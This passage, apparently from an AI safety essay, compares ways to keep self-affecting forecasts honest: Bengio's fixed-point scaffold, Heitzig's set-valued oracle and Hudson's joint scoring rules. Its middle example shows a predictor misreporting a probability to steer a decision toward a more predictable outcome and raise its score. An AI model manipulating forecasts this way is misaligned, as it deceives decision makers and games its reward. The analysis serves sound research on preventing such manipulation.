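A fixed dataset settles how the predictor learns, but somebody still has to decide what to release when the answer changes the outcome. Bengio and colleagues leave this to ordinary code around the predictor, which they call the scaffold. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability for outcome y given the inputs x, and "do" marks the release as an intervention. In words, the forecast must still be right after people have read it. For the company's profit, the equivalent condition is q = 4.2 + 0.6q, which gives 10.5. The marker has a whole range of solutions. The hospital that treats everyone at a forecast risk of 30% or more has none, because a forecast of 30% or more leads to a risk of 20%, and a lower forecast leads to a risk of 40%. The scaffold would then release the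 forecast that misses by the least, which is 30%, although it is right neither with treatment nor without it. When there are several solutions, the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can audit, for example by taking the one with the lower predicted risk of harm.

Heitzig wants to remove this choice as well. In his example, a founder's start-up has a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. Any rule for picking between them is a decision about the founder's future. His oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, the smallest set that contains exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on any part of it. When a higher forecast never lowers the result, and a range of forecasts never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its individual values, this set is the interval from the result with no information to the value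 that repeated asking would reach. For the company's profit, that is 6 to 10.5. The oracle has nothing left to choose, but investors get a less precise answer. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives the founder a range of 10% to 90%, which is of little use to her.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead asks for a separate forecast for each action that a decision maker might take. Each forecast is conditional on its action being taken, so it can't change its own outcome through the choice of action, though it can still influence that choice. Suppose one action gives the desired result half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and a single predictor is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If the predictor is honest and the decision maker takes the better action, its score averages −0.69. If it claims that the better action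 works only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the other one, whose result is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. If the decision maker takes the more predictable action, all the scores rise together and no predictor gains an advantage. The proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment. In those experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that the predictors had already learned. With this method, developers could score forecasts that had influenced decisions without rewarding that influence. But only the forecast for the action taken gets a score. Forecasts for the other actions can go out of date without anyone noticing, as a hospital's estimate of the risk without treatment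 can once it treats every patient.

Heitzig's oracle has a similar gap. It needs to know how people would react to every report it might make, and he lists as an open question how to estimate this when only the outcome of the report actually made can be observed. Those reactions can also change over time. If investors come to trust the oracle less, the developers can't detect this from withheld forecasts, because nobody reads those. The developers would have to ask the investors or look at what happened after published forecasts. Consequence-invariant training lets them use those outcomes as evidence in the next dataset, as long as they don't choose the next predictor by how well its own forecasts come true.
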